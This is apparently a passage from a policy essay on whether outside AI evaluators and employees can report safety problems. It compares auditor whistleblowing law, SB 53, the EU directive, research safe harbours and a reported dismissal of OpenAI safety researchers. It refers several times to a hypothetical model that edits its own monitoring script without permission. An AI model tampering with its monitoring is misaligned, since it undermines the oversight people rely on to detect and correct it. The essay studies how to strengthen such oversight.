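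*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* examines frauds that came to light at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Auditors revealed 14% of them, the same share as the media. Employees revealed 19%, industry regulators 16% and the SEC 6%. Auditors may have stopped other frauds quietly, which these figures would not include. Still, auditors had direct access to the accounts and a legal duty to report, yet they revealed fewer frauds than employees did. Requiring AI auditors to report would therefore not remove the need to protect staff who speak up.

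### What would AI need for this to work?

Under Section 10A, auditors ask fairly definite questions about whether the company broke a law, whether this matters to its accounts, and whether they can still give their standard opinion. These questions have no good equivalents for the model that edits its monitoring script. No law clearly forbids the developer to keep using the model, no standard sets how many edits are too many, and the evaluators have no standard opinion to withhold. The developer can therefore keep disputing the finding's severity until the training is over.

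Anthropic's accountants now have duties under Section 10A because its shares are publicly traded. If they learned that the company had broken an AI safety law, they would have to tell management unless the breach was clearly inconsequential. But the matter would reach the SEC only if it materially affected the accounts, and even the largest state fine would not be material to a company of that size.

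An AI rule could avoid much of the argument by depending on what happened instead of how serious it was. For example, it could require evaluators to notify a regulator if a model has changed its own monitoring without permission and the developer has not restored the monitoring and explained the cause within ten days. The evaluator and the developer could agree that this had happened even if they disagreed about the model's motives. The regulator would receive some reports of harmless cases, but there are few enough leading developers that it could handle them.

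Regulators would need the staff to investigate. According to GAO, the SEC's enforcement division handled about 600 cases in a year, and about 23% involved accounting or auditing. No American agency has a comparable record with AI. California's Office of Emergency Services mainly prepares for disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. The federal testing centre understands AI models but cannot punish companies as the SEC can. The EU's AI Office is closer to what is needed, because it specialises in AI and the European Commission can impose large fines.

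### Who does the law protect?

SB 53 protects a developer's employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have good reason to think the developer has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, they can tell California's Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. The developer may not punish them for doing so or use a contract to stop them.

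The evaluators in the invented case work for another organisation, so SB 53 does not cover them, even if they use desks and laptops at the developer. An early draft included contractors and unpaid advisers, but the final law does not. It also leaves out many of the developer's own staff, such as a product engineer who notices the edits by chance.

American securities law goes further. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after a series of accounting scandals, protects people who report suspected fraud at listed companies. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the protection covers contractors' employees. The National Law Review's *whistleblower protections and incentives auditors and accountants* quotes the reasoning that Congress had seen outside accountants and lawyers stay silent and wanted to encourage such people to speak up. A separate SEC rule forbids using a confidentiality agreement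 to stop someone from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC.

These protections cover reports of fraud rather than reports of danger. They might help the evaluators if a listed developer had told investors that its monitoring was reliable despite knowing it was not. If the developer had told investors nothing about its monitoring, the evaluators would have much less fraud to report.

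The EU offers better protection. Its Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 and covers people who work for a company's contractors. These workers are not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. The directive can also protect someone who goes public if the authorities fail to act in time or there is an imminent danger to the public. However, the authorities normally have three months to respond, and the next model's training would have begun by then. It is also uncertain how far the directive would help an American team working in San Francisco.

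### A safe harbour for independent researchers

Researchers who test public products without a contract may lose their accounts or face threats of a lawsuit, because many developers' terms of service forbid the kinds of request that a safety test involves. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could produce near-copies of film stills. When he opened another account and reported more results, the company banned him again.

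*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow rules on responsible disclosure (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend those people's accounts for the testing (a technical safe harbour). A university or another trusted body could vet applicants to keep criminals from posing as researchers, and researchers who lost their accounts could appeal.

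The technical promise may matter more in practice, because a developer can close an account in seconds without persuading a judge. But both promises would be voluntary, and neither would help the evaluators in the invented case, who signed a contract to see a model the public cannot use. They would need a clause modelled on Article 12, stating that a good-faith report to a named regulator does not breach the contract.

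### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also depend on people inside the developer, who may risk their jobs if they share too much. On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. A week later, the three published their letter to OpenAI's safety committee. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, with Korbak as METR's contact, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

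OpenAI said the three researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (CBS News, 2026) quotes a later statement in which the company said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies". OpenAI also denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026).

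The researchers described three different cases. Korbak said OpenAI had told him orally, not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. Wang said the reason in her case was that she had opened an executive's email. In their joint letter, Korbak and colleagues wrote that Wang had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, and that when she later clicked on a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

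Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, kept his managers informed, and understood that senior leaders supported the work. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

The two sides disagree most directly about the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the researchers say it was still developing them for the unprecedented Hugging Face investigation during the work. A dated copy of the rules that applied to Korbak's conversations could largely settle this, but OpenAI has not published one. It also has not said what information the researchers shared or with whom. The three researchers also mention rumours about a board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

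Without those facts, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI punished people for helping an evaluator or dismissed them for being careless with secrets. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the dismissals that it cannot publish without revealing more confidential information or risking a lawsuit. But if Korbak's account of what OpenAI told him is accurate, other employees have reason to be careful about what they tell METR, even if his dismissal was justified.

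### When evaluators rely on staff

An evaluator with thousands of transcripts and a few weeks to read them needs someone to point to the right ones. Suppose ten employees know that the developer has switched off a monitor, and each has a 30% chance of telling the evaluator. The chance that at least one does is 97%. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 5%, the overall chance falls to 40%. If only two people know, it falls from 51% to about 10%. Fear therefore reduces the chance of disclosure proportionally more when few people know about a problem, which may often be true of the most sensitive models.

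SB 53 protects these employees when they report to officials or to certain people inside the company, but not when they report to an outside evaluator. A member of the safety team who told METR about the disabled monitor would have less protection than one who told the Attorney General, even though METR might understand the problem much faster.

Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The protocols OpenAI published in November, when it named METR as an embedded assessor, include such rules. However, the prior approval required in Apollo's pilot also lets managers see which employees are talking to outsiders. Section 10A requires the audit committees of listed companies to let employees raise accounting concerns confidentially and anonymously. A developer's safety committee could usefully offer the same for safety concerns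 and pass them on to the evaluator.

Evaluators can also make themselves less dependent on any one person. Asking every member of a team the same questions makes it harder for managers to work out who mentioned the disabled monitor. If evaluators routinely request a list of all monitoring outages, an employee can alert them to a problem just by suggesting that they read the list carefully. Their contract could forbid the developer to punish staff for answering questions truthfully within agreed rules, and require it to say when one of the evaluators' main contacts leaves. The evaluators could then disclose the departure in their report, much as a company has to disclose that its financial auditor has left.
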